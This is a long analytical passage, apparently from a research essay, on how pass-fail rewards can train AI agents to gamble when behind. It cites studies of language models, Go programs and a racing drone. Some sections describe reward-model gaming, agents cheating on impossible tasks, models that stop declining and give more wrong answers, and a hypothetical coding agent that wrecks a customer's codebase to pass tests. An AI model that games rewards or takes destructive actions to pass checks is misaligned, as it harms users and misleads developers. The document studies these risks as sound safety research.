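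In another example, an agent chooses between a certain 2 and a machine that pays either 10 or 0. The agent believes the chance of a 10 is one in ten. If the machine's payout never changes, an agent with two tries should choose it 31 per cent of the time. If the machine drew a new payout on every pull, ReMax would value it at its average of 1 and never choose it. When the agent knows every value, the best policy is the ordinary one. So ReMax encourages exploration, meaning trying actions whose value is uncertain, but not gambles whose odds the agent already knows. Under a pass-fail reward, though, an action's average value is its chance of passing, so an agent trained with ReMax would still prefer the bold method when behind.

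### Progress rewards and rescaling

Developers often add rewards for progress, which sounds like a cure for gambling, since the careful agent makes more progress. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, studied a form of progress reward that leaves the best policy exactly as it was. The developer chooses a potential $\Phi(s)$, a number for how promising each state $s$ looks, and adds

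$$F = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

whenever the agent moves from $s$ to $s'$, where $\gamma$ is the discount factor. *Progress Reward Model for Reinforcement Learning via Large Language Models* (2026) gives the proof for a success-only reward. The added terms lower the value of every action in state $s$ by the same amount, $\Phi(s)$, so the ranking of the actions doesn't change.

In the example of the repair with forty unit tests, the potential could be the share of tests passed, with no discounting. If 36 pass at the start, the potential is 0.9. The careful patch gains 0.075 by raising the count to 39. But the potential has to be zero at the end of an episode for the guarantee to hold, as *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) notes, so the final step subtracts 0.975. Shaping therefore lowers the patch's total reward by 0.9, and it lowers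 the rewrite's by the same amount, however the rewrite turns out. The average reward is now −0.88 for the patch and −0.70 for the rewrite, so the gap is still 0.18. The progress rewards may help the agent learn faster, but it still learns to choose the rewrite.

Progress rewards that don't follow this formula can change the best policy, for better or worse. According to *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026), bonuses repeated at every step can favour longer runs. *Tev* (Hu, Pramanick and colleagues, 2026) changes the objective on purpose. Its long tasks give a reward of 1 for a pass plus a quarter of the final progress, which the agent keeps. At that weight, the patch would earn 0.26 and the rewrite 0.35, so the agent would still gamble. The weight on progress would have to exceed about 0.48 to stop it.

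Rescaling rewards within a batch doesn't remove the incentive either. GRPO replaces each reward in a group of attempts with

$$\hat A_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R)}{\text{std}(R) + \epsilon},$$

where $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Every attempt in the group loses the same amount and is then divided by the same positive number, so their order stays the same. *Policy invariance under reward transformations* treats this kind of change as familiar from utility theory. The division does shift attention between tasks. According to *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning*, it weights a task with pass rate $p$ by $1/\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, which is 2 at a pass rate of 50 per cent and 6.7 at either 2.3 or 97.7 per cent. SWE-Master's developers left the division out to avoid that effect.

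### Payment in proportion to quality

If the reward is $R = cQ$ for some positive constant $c$, the careful method earns $60c$ and the bold one $55c$. A straight line passes the concavity test, so the careful method also earns more on easier and harder tasks.

$Q$ is hard to measure. When Fu and colleagues trained a small model directly on a reward model's scores, the scores kept rising while the answers got worse. On AlpacaEval 2.0, which compared the trained model's answers with the starting model's, the trained model won 0.1 per cent of comparisons after a correction for length. Its answers were more than twice as long.

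Their best remedy was the S-shaped curve, which won 70.8 per cent, so the reward that best resisted gaming also favours some gambling. But a simple rescaling that sets the lowest score so far to 0 and the highest to 1 is close to a straight line, and it won 67.0 per cent. Another straight-line rescaling, by the running average and standard deviation, won 0.03 per cent. In a separate test, capping the scores also reduced gaming. A cap on an otherwise straight line gives no reason to gamble, because it only bends the curve downward. These results come from one small model, but they suggest that a developer can limit gaming without accepting gambling.

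Hu and colleagues designed their progress measure more carefully. For each of 1,170 tasks, a program builds a complete, correct answer and hides it, then corrupts the files that the agent receives, so it can grade any half-finished state against the hidden answer. A task enters the collection only if 14 attempts to cheat the progress score all earn 0. The code that scores progress shares nothing with the code that decides a pass. Such a measure is possible because the developers know the answer before the task exists, which isn't true of most work that people want done.

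| Reward rule | Where it favours spread |
|---|---|
| Win or lose against a fixed reference | Below the reference |
| Share of wins against equal rivals | Nowhere, unless the agent is worse than its rivals |
| Only the best of a group wins | Below the best rival, where most attempts are |
| Weighted sum of rubric criteria | Nowhere, if partial work earns partial credit |
| Rubric score with a cut-off | Below the cut-off |
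| S-shaped win rate | Below the reference, more gently |
| Pass-fail with a step limit | Below the mark; a tighter limit puts more agents there |
| Penalty for wrong answers, 0 for declining | Below the mark, but only for gambles likely enough to beat declining |
| Best of several graded scores | Everywhere |
| At least one pass in several independent tries | Below the mark |
| MaxRL | Below the mark, with more weight on hard tasks |
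| Tail-Likelihood RL, graded rewards | Everywhere |
| ReMax | Wherever the agent is unsure what an action is worth; otherwise as the underlying reward does |
| Potential-based progress rewards | No change to the underlying reward |
| Rescaling within a group | No change on any single task |
| Payment in proportion to quality | Nowhere |

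## Whether training teaches an agent to gamble

Reinforcement learning makes an action more common when it earns a reward, so an agent can learn to gamble only if it tries gambling during training. A reward rule that favours a reckless method can therefore still produce a careful agent if the agent never tries that method.

### From one attempt in a hundred

Consider again the agent that repairs a file manager and is behind. Its reckless method passes 30 per cent of the time and its careful method 5 per cent. If it uses the reckless method with probability $p$, its average reward is

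$$J = 0.30\,p + 0.05\,(1-p) = 0.05 + 0.25\,p.$$

Training doesn't set $p$ directly. It adjusts a number $\theta$, the strength of the agent's preference for the reckless method, and $p = 1/(1+e^{-\theta})$. Policy-gradient methods, the family that includes GRPO, change $\theta$ in proportion to how fast the average reward rises with it:

$$\frac{dJ}{d\theta} = 0.25\,p\,(1-p).$$

The push towards the reckless method is 0.0625 when the agent uses it half the time, but 0.0025 when the agent uses it 1 per cent of the time. In the table, each training step is assumed to add exactly this push to $\theta$.

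| Reckless attempts at the start | First push | Steps until half of attempts are reckless |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.0225 | about 50 |
| 1% | 0.0025 | about 430 |
| 0.1% | 0.00025 | about 4,050 |

The push toward gambling never reaches zero, so in this model the agent always ends up reckless, and only the time this takes can vary. The model crudely treats a whole attempt as one choice between two actions, but this is close to how the algorithms work. *Uncalibrated Reasoning* (2025) points out that GRPO and RLOO give every token of an answer the same credit, which amounts to treating the answer as a single action.

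Real training has to estimate the push toward or away from recklessness from a limited number of attempts. If the agent is reckless 1 per cent of the time, 92 per cent of groups of eight contain only careful attempts. Under GRPO, those groups provide no information about the reckless method. When a group contains one reckless attempt, that attempt will probably fail, but the careful attempts will probably fail too, in which case GRPO does not penalize the reckless one.

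Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026), in *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, measured how rare an action can be before training fails to reinforce it. They trained small language models from scratch on 9 million text puzzles, in which a player has to get past obstacles such as a locked chest. Normally, each try with the key has an 80 per cent chance of opening the chest. Occasionally the lock has been changed, and the key never works but a hammer does. The player earns 1 for leaving the room within a step limit and 0 otherwise. If the lock is changed in 5 per cent of games and the key has already failed twice, the hammer has a 57 per cent chance of working on the last try, compared with 35 per cent for the key.

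Because the researchers wrote the training games, they could control how often the models had seen anyone switch to the hammer in time. When the switch appeared in 1 of 23 such decisions, nine of ten reinforcement learning runs with small groups learned it. When it appeared in 1 of 232 decisions or fewer, none of 90 runs did. In those 90 runs, reinforcement learning cut the hammer's already small probability by between a quarter and a half, because the key usually worked and kept earning rewards.

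Whether a run would learn to switch to the hammer was predictable before training from the expected number of groups in which at least one attempt would switch and win. A run had an even chance of learning the switch with about 35 such groups, one chance in ten with 10, and nine in ten with 80. Extra winners in the same group added little, so with the same total number of attempts, nine of ten runs succeeded with groups of 4 or 16 but only one of ten with groups of 256. With four to eight times as much training, 15 of 20 runs learned a switch that no run had learned before.

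If the same threshold applied to the file-repair agent, a reckless method that it tried 1 per cent of the time would need about 12,000 attempts, or 1,500 groups of eight, to reach it. A method tried 0.1 per cent of the time would need about 117,000 attempts. A developer could plausibly run that many. The Fortran training run by Boruch-Gruszecki and colleagues made about 172,000 attempts, starting from a success rate of one in 1,100. But the figure of 35 depends on the puzzle and the training recipe, and a lower learning rate doubled or tripled it, so these estimates are only rough.

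Developers also have good reasons to make rare successes easier to learn from. *Risk-Sensitive RL for Alleviating Exploration Dilemmas in Large Language Models* (2025) adds a preference for risk to GRPO. For one model on one mathematics benchmark, this raised the chance that a single attempt was right from 7.5 to 12.2 per cent, and the chance that at least one of 32 attempts was right from 25.0 to 33.7 per cent. Such a method would probably also help a coding agent find an unlikely and destructive way to pass.

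### The hot stove

A learner that avoids whatever went badly stops collecting evidence about it, so it never corrects an impression formed by early bad luck. An uncertain option is more likely to start badly, so the learner ends up looking cautious. Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, called this the hot stove effect, after a cat that sits on a hot stove and then avoids warm ones too, never finding out that they are pleasant. They offered it as an alternative to the usual idea that people and organisations dislike risk.

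In *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs*, Denrell extends the argument to learners that choose a disappointing option less often but don't avoid it completely. These learners still correct their overestimates better than their underestimates. A policy-gradient learner fits this description because it lowers the probability of choosing an action that does badly.

In *The role of beginner's luck in learning to prefer risky patches* (2013), house sparrows searched for seeds in wells that were either constant or variable, and their early success shaped which kind they came to prefer. Many learned to avoid the variable wells even though those wells were profitable. They still got some of the benefit by joining sparrows that preferred the variable wells.

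This makes a gamble harder to learn, but a pass-fail reward weakens the effect for an agent that is behind. If the reward were quality itself, one ruined module would earn far less than a steady 60 out of 100, but under a pass-fail reward both fail and earn zero.

Suppose a learner chooses between the careful and bold methods from the bell-curve example, repeating its last method after a pass and switching after a failure. Biologists call this habit win–stay lose–shift and have seen it in monkeys and people. When the learner is behind, the careful method passes 2.3 per cent of the time and the bold one 15.9 per cent, and the learner ends up using the bold one in 54 per cent of attempts. When it is ahead, the careful method passes 97.7 per cent of the time and the bold one 63.1 per cent, and it uses the bold one in only 6 per cent of attempts. The learner has no information about where the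 pass mark is, and moves away from the careful method when behind only because that method keeps failing.

The hot stove effect also can't protect a user from a rare disaster, such as lost data, that the learner hasn't experienced. People similarly tend to give rare outcomes too little weight when they learn the odds by trying, though they tend to give them too much when they are told the odds, as Houston and Rosenström (2023) note in *A critical review of risk-sensitive foraging*.

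An early failure to learn is not necessarily permanent. When Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues gave more training to models that had failed to learn the hammer, 21 of 30 learned it. Nine of ten models that started fresh learned it, but the difference could be due to chance.

### Keeping score

An agent should gamble only when it is behind, so it needs some record of its progress. Suppose it needs 3 points from two tasks. The first gives 1 or 2 points with equal probability, whatever the agent does. On the second, a safe method always earns 1 point, while a risky one earns 2 points 40 per cent of the time and otherwise nothing.

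| What the agent does on the second task | Chance of reaching 3 points |
|---|---|
| Always plays safe | 50% |
| Always takes the risk | 40% |
| Plays safe with 2 points, takes the risk with 1 | 70% |

An agent can follow the third plan only if it remembers its first score. Otherwise, its best option is to play safe every time, so training would never teach it to gamble.

Ávila Pires, Rowland and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming*, study this problem in general. Ordinary reinforcement learning looks for a policy that depends only on the current state, and for many goals other than the highest average, including a pass mark, the best policy may not be of that kind. Their remedy is to add to the state a running total of past rewards, which they call the stock:

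$$c_{t+1} = \frac{c_t + r_{t+1}}{\gamma},$$

where $r_{t+1}$ is the latest reward and $\gamma$ the discount factor. Without discounting, $\gamma$ is 1 and the stock is a plain sum. A designer who wants the agent to beat a certain total starts the stock at minus that total, and the agent succeeds if the stock finishes above zero. Farhi's method of adding the return still needed does much the same job.

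The method also keeps the whole distribution of possible returns, not just the average. With these two changes, a single agent trained on the video game Pong could aim for different final scores within a range, depending on the stock the researchers gave it at the start. So a learner can adjust its play to a running total if its designers supply one.

Ávila Pires and colleagues also found that a pass mark can cause problems when a task has no deadline. Suppose an agent can collect 1 point and finish, or wait and collect nothing, and it passes if its total ever rises above zero. Waiting a step doesn't reduce its chance of passing, since it can collect the point later. A planner that judges each action by the best outcome still possible after it may therefore wait every time and never pass. A step limit removes the problem, because waiting at the last step means failing.

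Language model agents usually don't need a separate total, because their input includes a record of their past actions. The puzzle models learned to use that record. When the lock changed in 5 per cent of games, a model that had seen the key fail once put 22 per cent of its bet on the hammer before reinforcement learning and 10 per cent afterwards. After two failures, training raised the hammer's share from 56 to 77 per cent. Training therefore made the models bet more on the key while it was still the better choice, and move away from it faster when it wasn't. On new problems, the trained models closed 74 to 95 per cent of the gap in reward between the untrained models and the best possible player.

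The result is good evidence that a pass-fail reward teaches a model to choose whichever action is more likely to pass in its current situation. But a failed hammer in this game does no more damage than a failed key, so the result can't show how much quality a model will sacrifice for a better chance of passing.

A coding agent with hidden tests has a harder job, because its record doesn't include its score. Training may also make its estimate of that score worse. *Uncalibrated Reasoning* found that GRPO makes models overconfident about outcomes that depend on chance, and an overconfident agent is more likely to choose the careful method.

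### Practice tasks and real ones

The codebase an agent wrecks in training is usually a disposable copy, but in use it may belong to a customer. An agent that learned to rewrite whole modules in a sandbox might not do so on real work, in which case the harm would be small.

The puzzle experiments suggest that at least some habits spread well beyond the cases in which models learn them. The models practised on nine rules, each pairing an obstacle with its usual tool. In 138 of 210 runs, the model learned to switch tools for none of the rules. In 53 it learned to switch for all nine, and in only 19 did it learn to switch for some but not all. In one run, the model never tried the alternative tool for one of the rules, yet its probability of switching under that rule rose by 93 percentage points. It seems to have learned a general habit of trying the other tool after the usual one fails.

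That is a small generalization, because all nine rules belong to the same game and share the same structure. A real repository differs from a training one in many ways that a model could notice, such as the presence of a user who objects. Other training may also teach the model to be careful in real repositories, as OpenAI intended when it rewarded a model for leaving a user's edits alone. Still, a pass-fail reward doesn't teach the agent that an action acceptable in the sandbox would be unacceptable elsewhere. If the model can't distinguish the two settings, it will probably act the same way in both.

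Some researchers change models' attitudes to risk directly, but this doesn't show whether pass-fail rewards teach a model to gamble. *Risk Profiling and Modulation for LLMs* (2025) fine-tuned six language models on choices generated from a fixed utility function, which gave the models examples to copy. A model rewarded only for passing has to learn its attitude to risk by trial and error.

### People who need a minimum to be paid

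Experiments with people avoid the exploration problem, because the experimenter can describe the options or let people try them in advance. Pietras and Hackenberg (2001), in *Risk-Sensitive Choice in Humans as a Function of an Earnings Budget*, gave three adults repeated choices between a fixed number of points and a variable one. The participants could exchange their points for money only if they earned enough within a block of trials. They generally chose the fixed points if those would meet the requirement, and otherwise chose the variable points.

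The pass mark can also be a time limit. In *Human Risky Choice Under Temporal Constraints* (Pietras, Locey and Hackenberg, 2003), four adults chose between trials of fixed and variable length with the same average, and had to finish five trials within the limit to keep their points. Their choices again matched the prediction, and they strongly preferred the fixed trials when those left enough time. Similarly, a driver with 40 minutes for a journey that reliably takes 35 on the main road has good reason to stay on it.

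A study of three or four people can show that the behaviour exists but not how common it is. *Sex differences in risk sensitivity under positive and negative budgets* used a similar computer task and found the predicted reversal among men, who took risks when the steady option was not enough to meet the requirement and avoided them when it was. Women behaved differently. These studies and the sales-quota experiments are good evidence that people often respond to a pass mark as the theory predicts, at least when they understand the rule.

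### Birds that must survive the night

Animals have to discover the odds for themselves, which makes them a closer match for a reinforcement learner. In 1981 the biologist David Stephens modelled a small bird in winter that must build up enough energy by dusk to survive until morning. It can feed at a steady place or a variable one with the same average. If $x_0$ is the bird's energy now, $g$ its average gain per hour, $s$ the hours left and $x_s$ the energy it needs, it should choose the variable place when

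$$x_0 + g s < x_s.$$

The same sum determines whether an agent with several steps left is behind. A bird that has 4 units, needs 10 by dusk and gains 1 an hour should take risks if dusk is five hours away, because it can expect to reach only 9. With seven hours left, it should feed at the steady place.

The yellow-eyed juncos behaved this way, but most later experiments gave the rule less support. Houston and Rosenström report that Kacelnik and El Mouden (2013) found the predicted switch in only 10 of 35 studies that varied animals' energy budgets. Animals' reactions to individual results also conflict with the rule. Rats that get a good result from a variable option are very likely to choose it again, and many animals leave an option after a bad result. A bird that follows Stephens's rule should never leave the variable option because of a loss, since the loss puts it even further behind.

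This record is a reason to doubt that a learner will behave optimally just because it faces a pass mark. The animals may have been following the kind of simple learning habits that produce the hot stove effect, or the experiments may have tested the wrong prediction. Houston and Rosenström point out that a laboratory may not reproduce the conditions in which the animal's behaviour evolved. An animal has to survive many nights, and a bird that barely survives this one starts tomorrow with almost no energy. Energy above tonight's minimum therefore helps it later, so the long-run value of energy follows a curve instead of a step.

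A second pass mark changes the prediction again. Rufous hummingbirds preferred a food source with medium variability to both a steadier one and a more variable one. One explanation is that a bird needs a certain amount of energy to survive and more to reproduce, and a source with medium variability sometimes provides enough to reproduce without putting the bird's survival at risk.

An agent in training resembles the bird in Stephens's model more than a real bird does. Its environment resets after each task, so failing one doesn't affect the next, and its reward is exactly the step function in the model. It also practises many thousands of times. The animal studies are therefore weak evidence that a trained agent won't gamble, but they are a reason to observe its behaviour instead of deducing it from the reward.

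### Language models that stop saying "I don't know"

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have trained the same language model with a pass-fail reward and with a graded one, then compared how much risk each version takes. The coin-game trial only prompted models that were already trained, Li and colleagues compared paired training runs by the number of problems solved, and tests of whether agents break rules on impossible tasks measure cheating. *Can Large Language Models Develop Gambling Addiction?* put the target in the prompt, so it couldn't affect the models' training. Across four models, the same additions to the prompt tended to increase risky betting, with some models raising their stakes after a win and others continuing to bet whether they won or lost.

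The closest comparison is *TruthRL*, which trained two small models to answer factual questions with two different rewards. One gave 1 for a right answer and −1 for anything else, including "I don't know". The other gave 0 for declining to answer. Declining is a safe choice with a middling result, while a guess may turn out better or worse, so a model that stops declining has accepted a wider spread of outcomes.

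Under the first reward, the model learns nothing from a GRPO group that contains only wrong answers and refusals, because they all earn −1. If the group also contains a right answer, the refusals score below the group's average and become less common. Training with this reward can therefore make refusals less common but never more common. Under the second reward, a group of wrong answers and refusals makes refusals more common.

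The table gives averages over four sets of questions for Llama 3.1 8B, one of the two models. The second half of the table gives the results when the model could consult retrieved documents.

| Setting | Training | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No documents | None | 32.1% | 53.1% | 14.8% |
| No documents | Pass-fail | 36.7% | 63.3% | 0.0% |
| No documents | 0 for declining | 31.0% | 20.5% | 48.5% |
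| With documents | None | 37.7% | 54.1% | 8.2% |
| With documents | Pass-fail | 52.2% | 47.7% | 0.1% |
| With documents | 0 for declining | 44.4% | 18.8% | 36.8% |

Without documents, pass-fail training raised the model's right answers by 4.6 points and its wrong answers by 10.2 points. If a wrong answer does as much harm as a right answer does good, training made the model worse. The other model, Qwen2.5 7B, showed the same pattern, with wrong answers rising from 61.4 to 70.6 per cent. *KARL* (2026), which also compared rewards for factual questions, found that a pass-fail reward improved accuracy, even on tasks unlike the training ones, but that the model stopped declining to answer altogether.

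These models gave up a safe option to improve their chance of passing, as predicted. The experiment couldn't test the other half of the prediction, that they would return to the safe option when ahead, because declining always earned −1 and so guessing was never worse. In bug repair, a careful patch can pass, so an agent that is ahead has something to lose by gambling.

Better skill can easily hide the extra risk. With the documents, the pass-fail model gave 14.5 points more right answers than before training and 6.4 points fewer wrong ones, so a developer who looked only at those two numbers would see only progress. But it was still wrong on 47.7 per cent of questions and declined almost none, while the model that earned 0 for declining was wrong on 18.8 per cent.

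## What Go programs and racing drones do when losing

Unlike the question-answering models, programs that play the board game Go are sometimes far ahead as well as far behind. Developers have trained most of the strong ones only on wins and losses.

Two Go players take turns placing stones on a grid, usually 19 by 19 lines. At the end, each player scores one point for every intersection they occupy or surround. White also receives a bonus called komi, typically 7.5 points, because Black moves first. A win by half a point counts the same as a win by fifty.

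### Winning by a little

AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, picks its moves with Monte Carlo tree search, which explores many possible continuations and favours moves with a high estimated chance of winning. Morandin, Amato and colleagues (2018) point out in *SAI* that such programs choose weaker moves once they are ahead and often win by small margins. These programs also play badly in handicap games, where the weaker player starts with extra stones.

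The formula behind their own program, SAI, makes the reason easy to see. It estimates the chance of winning as

$$\rho(x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta(\alpha + x)}},$$

where $\alpha$ is the expected lead in points (komi included), $\beta$ measures how settled the game is, and $x$ is a number of imaginary bonus points, normally 0. Suppose $\beta$ is 0.3. In an even position, a move that gains one extra point raises the chance of winning from 50 to 57.4 per cent. For a player who is 20 points ahead, the same move raises it from 99.75 to 99.82 per cent, so the program has almost no reason to prefer it.

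Morandin, Amato and colleagues (2019) measured winning margins on the small 9×9 board in a sequel, *SAI*. Leela Zero, an open-source program modelled on AlphaGo's successor, won all 200 of its games against a weak version of SAI. A strong version of SAI, set to aim for a high score, won 194 of 200 against the same opponent. Two strong amateurs scored 20 wins by each program without knowing which program had played them. Leela Zero won by 6.3 points on average and SAI by 16.0. The amateurs found no poor moves by the winner in 11 of the Leela Zero games and 18 of the SAI games.

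To aim for a high score, SAI estimates its chance of winning as if it had a points penalty. This lowers the estimate from near 100 per cent to a range where one extra point makes a visible difference. The table shows averages for three strong networks playing White against the weak one.

| How SAI rates a position when ahead | Games won | Average winning margin |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of winning, no penalty | 97.2% | 7.5 |
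| Average over every penalty from zero to the one that evens the game | 96.5% | 16.6 |
| Always the penalty that evens the game | 80.8% | 31.2 |

The middle setting more than doubled the margin and won almost as many games, so the points that the ordinary program gave away had done little to make its wins safer. A pass-fail agent that is ahead has good reason to give up points for a safer win, but a program that can't tell two moves apart may give them up without making the win any safer.

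A Go program that is ahead may even take extra risks by accident. In *MCTS with Information Sharing*, a thesis about the Go program Pachi, Baudiš (2011) observes that strong humans with a large lead defend their weak spots and avoid unclear fights. A search program in the same position plays moves that do little to protect its stones, and carelessly enters dangerous sequences.

### Moves that lose faster

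In a handicap game, each extra stone is worth about 14 points, so a strong player who gives several starts far behind. Baudiš notes that strong humans then tend to play patiently and wait for mistakes, while in an even game that is going badly they set up complications that are hard to read. A search program always picks the move with the highest estimated chance of winning. When it is behind, that tends to be the move its random simulations get most wrong, rather than the sophisticated trap it would ideally be, so the program ends up making "trivially refutable moves".

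One explanation is that the program is gambling sensibly. Losing by 80 points is no worse for it than losing by 20, so an attack with a small chance of success is better than playing safely and losing, as it was for the robot football team that was a goal down.

Baudiš blames a low signal-to-noise ratio instead. With $\beta$ at 0.3, a player 20 points behind has a 0.25 per cent chance of winning, and a move that is one point better raises it to 0.33 per cent. If each simulated game is an independent win or loss, the program needs about 31,000 simulations of each move before that difference is twice its typical random error. In an even position, about 360 are enough. A program that has time for far fewer simulations than it needs chooses almost at random among moves that all look lost. The all-tests reward causes a similar problem when every attempt in a group fails.

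A program that stops making the strange moves should win less often if they are good gambles, and more often if they come from a search that can't rank moves.

### AlphaGo's fourth game against Lee Sedol

Lee lost the first three games of his 2016 match against AlphaGo and won the fourth. According to the American Go E-Journal's *Lee Sedol Notches Win Against AlphaGo in DeepMind Challenge Game 4* (2016), AlphaGo held a strong position for the first half of that game. Lee then played move 78, which the commentator Michael Redmond called brilliant, and AlphaGo replied with a mistake. *Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) records that expert players judged AlphaGo's moves from 79 to 87 to be poor. AlphaGo resigned about 90 moves later, when its estimated chance of winning was below 20 per cent.

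Moves 79 to 87 were probably not the gambles of a losing program, because AlphaGo's estimate of its chance of winning did not drop sharply until move 87. Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, posted during the game that AlphaGo had not detected its mistake until that move, then explained that he meant only the output of the value network, the part that estimates the chance of winning. WGBH's *After Three Losses, Master Go Player Scores a Win Against Computer* (2016) quotes him as saying that the estimate was around 70 per cent at move 79 and "then dived on move 87".

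AlphaGo estimated that it was ahead when it played almost all of those moves, so neither explanation for bad play when behind applies to them. *Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning* attributes the moves to the search, which discards continuations that look irrelevant. Lee's move was so unlike the positions in AlphaGo's training that the program misjudged its importance.

After move 87 the program did have a reason to gamble, and it played on for some time before resigning. Reporters in Seoul noticed that some of its moves looked more like mistakes than strategies, according to Inverse's *Why Lee Sedol Finally Beat Google's AlphaGo at Go*. Such moves fit either explanation. Hassabis said after the game that his team wasn't yet sure what had happened.

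### Moving the target score

Programmers can test the two explanations directly with a technique called dynamic komi. The program plays under the real rules but evaluates its moves as if it had bonus points when it is behind, or a penalty when it is ahead. With a 20-point bonus, a player who is 20 points behind has a 50 per cent chance of winning under the adjusted score, and gaining one point again raises that to 57.4 per cent. The program now plays to lose by less than 20 points, which is a poor goal for an agent rewarded only for winning.

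Baudiš tried several versions in Pachi. The simplest sets the adjustment from the number of handicap stones $H$ and the move number $t$:

$$K = 7H\left(1 - \frac{t}{200}\right).$$

If Pachi receives six handicap stones, it starts by playing as if it had to win by an extra 42 points. This extra margin falls to 21 points by move 100 and to zero by move 200. Another version repeatedly checks the estimated chance of winning during the search and moves the target by one point whenever the estimate leaves a chosen range. The best range was 45 to 50 per cent, so Pachi always played as if it were slightly behind. Baudiš limited the bonus to 30 points and removed it once the game was 95 per cent complete, because by then the program has to actually win or resign.

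The first version helped Pachi when it received handicap stones but not when it gave them, while the second helped in both cases. In even games, Pachi with the second version beat Pachi without it 54.2 per cent of the time when each side had 3.6 minutes for the whole game, and 58.3 per cent with 30 minutes. The advantage showed no sign of shrinking with more thinking time, though each win rate has a margin of error of 3.4 points. If random noise were the only problem, the advantage should have shrunk, because more simulations average the noise out. Some of the trouble probably comes from simulations that consistently misjudge certain moves, which repetition doesn't correct.

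Wu, Wu and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-Labelled Value Networks for Computer Go*, tested dynamic komi in a program with a neural value network like AlphaGo's. Their network estimates the chance of winning at 41 values of komi at once, so the program can look up its chances against a shifted target. The table shows how often the program beat a baseline program in handicap games. It evidently gave the handicap stones, since its win rate falls as their number rises.

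| Handicap stones | Ordinary target | Shifted target |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 74.0% | 80.0% |
| 2 | 50.0% | 57.2% |
| 3 | 30.4% | 41.6% |
| 4 | 10.8% | 18.4% |

A program won more often when it stopped playing directly for the win, and the relative gain was largest with four handicap stones, where it started furthest behind. This is strong evidence that its usual moves when behind were bad gambles.

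Morandin and colleagues found something similar in SAI, but only in the most lopsided games. They had three strong networks give two stones to a much weaker one on the 9×9 board, with a komi of 6.5 points as partial compensation. Two of the three won less than 5 per cent of these games without an imaginary bonus, and 12.0 and 22.5 per cent with a moderate one. The third network, which had done better without the bonus, gained nothing from it. In less extreme handicap games the results were inconsistent.

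The imaginary bonus did harm against an equal opponent. The next table shows how often a strong SAI network won as Black against itself. In the middle column, it shifted the target both when it was ahead and when it was behind. In the last column, it shifted the target only when it estimated its chance of winning at over 50 per cent, so it played normally when behind.

| Size of the shift | Shifted in all positions | Shifted only when ahead |
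|---|---|---|
| None | 30.0% | 30.0% |
| Moderate | 22.5% | 31.7% |
| Large | 11.5% | 29.3% |
| Largest | 0.8% | 26.8% |

Aiming for a narrower defeat when behind lost the network most of its wins, while aiming for a higher score when ahead did little harm. Its ordinary play when behind must therefore have included useful moves, as the gambling explanation predicts. The experiment doesn't show whether those were the risky ones.

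The strength of the opponent probably explains why the same change helped in one case and hurt in the other. Suppose White is 40 points behind with 100 of her own moves left, and a weaker Black loses half a point per move on average. White can expect to win by 10 points if she plays normally, so she isn't really behind. But a program that learned by playing itself estimates its chances against an opponent as strong as itself, so it treats the game as lost and gambles when it could wait, as the strong humans do. The program's estimate would be right against an equal opponent, because White could not expect to catch up by playing normally.

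### KataGo's small reward for points

According to the 2018 paper on SAI, developers avoid rewarding the final score directly, though it might seem to prevent both small wins and wild losses, because it can favour gambles that usually lose. A search that averages scores would prefer a 10 per cent chance of winning by 100 points, with a 5-point loss otherwise, to a certain win by half a point. The gamble averages 5.5 points but loses nine games in ten.

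KataGo, an open-source program, adds a limited reward for points to the reward for winning. Wu (2020), in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*, gives the total for a final score difference of $x$ as

$$u(x) = \text{sign}(x) + c \cdot \frac{2}{\pi}\arctan\left(\frac{x - x_0}{b}\right).$$

The first term is 1 for a win and −1 for a loss. In the second, $b$ is the width of the board and $x_0$ is the score the network predicts at the start of each search. The weight $c$ was 0.5 for the first two days of training and 0.4 after that. The arctangent curve is steepest at $x_0$ and flattens out on both sides, so the program always has an incentive to gain a few points over its predicted score but little incentive to seek a huge win.

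With $c$ at 0.4 on a full-sized board, one extra point near $x_0$ is worth about two thirds of a percentage point in the chance of winning. A program that is 30 points behind can therefore still distinguish good moves from bad ones.

The formula also discourages long shots. Suppose KataGo predicts that quiet play will lose by exactly 30 points, while a desperate attack would win by one point with probability $p$ and otherwise lose by 60. Under a win-or-lose reward, the attack is worth trying at any $p$ above zero. With the points term, quiet play earns −1 and the attack earns $1.26p - 1.256(1-p)$ on average, so $p$ has to exceed about 10 per cent.

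But KataGo's points term can never subtract more than 0.4, however large the loss. An attack with more than a 15 per cent chance of that one-point win is therefore worth trying, even if failure would lose the whole board. The points term reduces the incentive to gamble but doesn't remove it.

Wu added the points reward to make KataGo more useful for analysing human games and for playing with handicaps. About 5 per cent of its training games were handicap games, and KataGo played lost games to the end instead of resigning. None of Wu's comparison runs removed only the points reward, so its effect on play from behind is unmeasured. A run without the network's score and ownership predictions needed about 1.65 times as much training to reach the same strength, but that result is about what the network learns to predict, not about the reward.

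### A racing drone that ignores its rival

Go has no element of chance, so a player can gamble only by creating positions that one of the players may misread. In drone racing, pilots steer small quadcopters through a series of gates, and flying faster or cutting closer to a gate raises the chance of a crash.

*Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning* (Kaufmann, Bauersfeld and colleagues, 2023) describes Swift, a drone that won 15 of 25 races against three human champions. In training, Swift earned reward for getting closer to the next gate, keeping that gate in its camera's view and flying smoothly, and it lost 5 for a crash, but it earned nothing for winning. It also received no information about its rival, so it couldn't adjust its flying to whether it was ahead or behind.

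Kaufmann and colleagues say that Swift always flies for the fastest expected time, potentially risking "too much when in the lead and too little when trailing". Human pilots with a clear lead can slow down to avoid a crash. Four of Swift's ten losses involved a collision with the opponent, four involved a collision with a gate, and in the other two Swift was slower.

### Ten points for a gate, if you are in front

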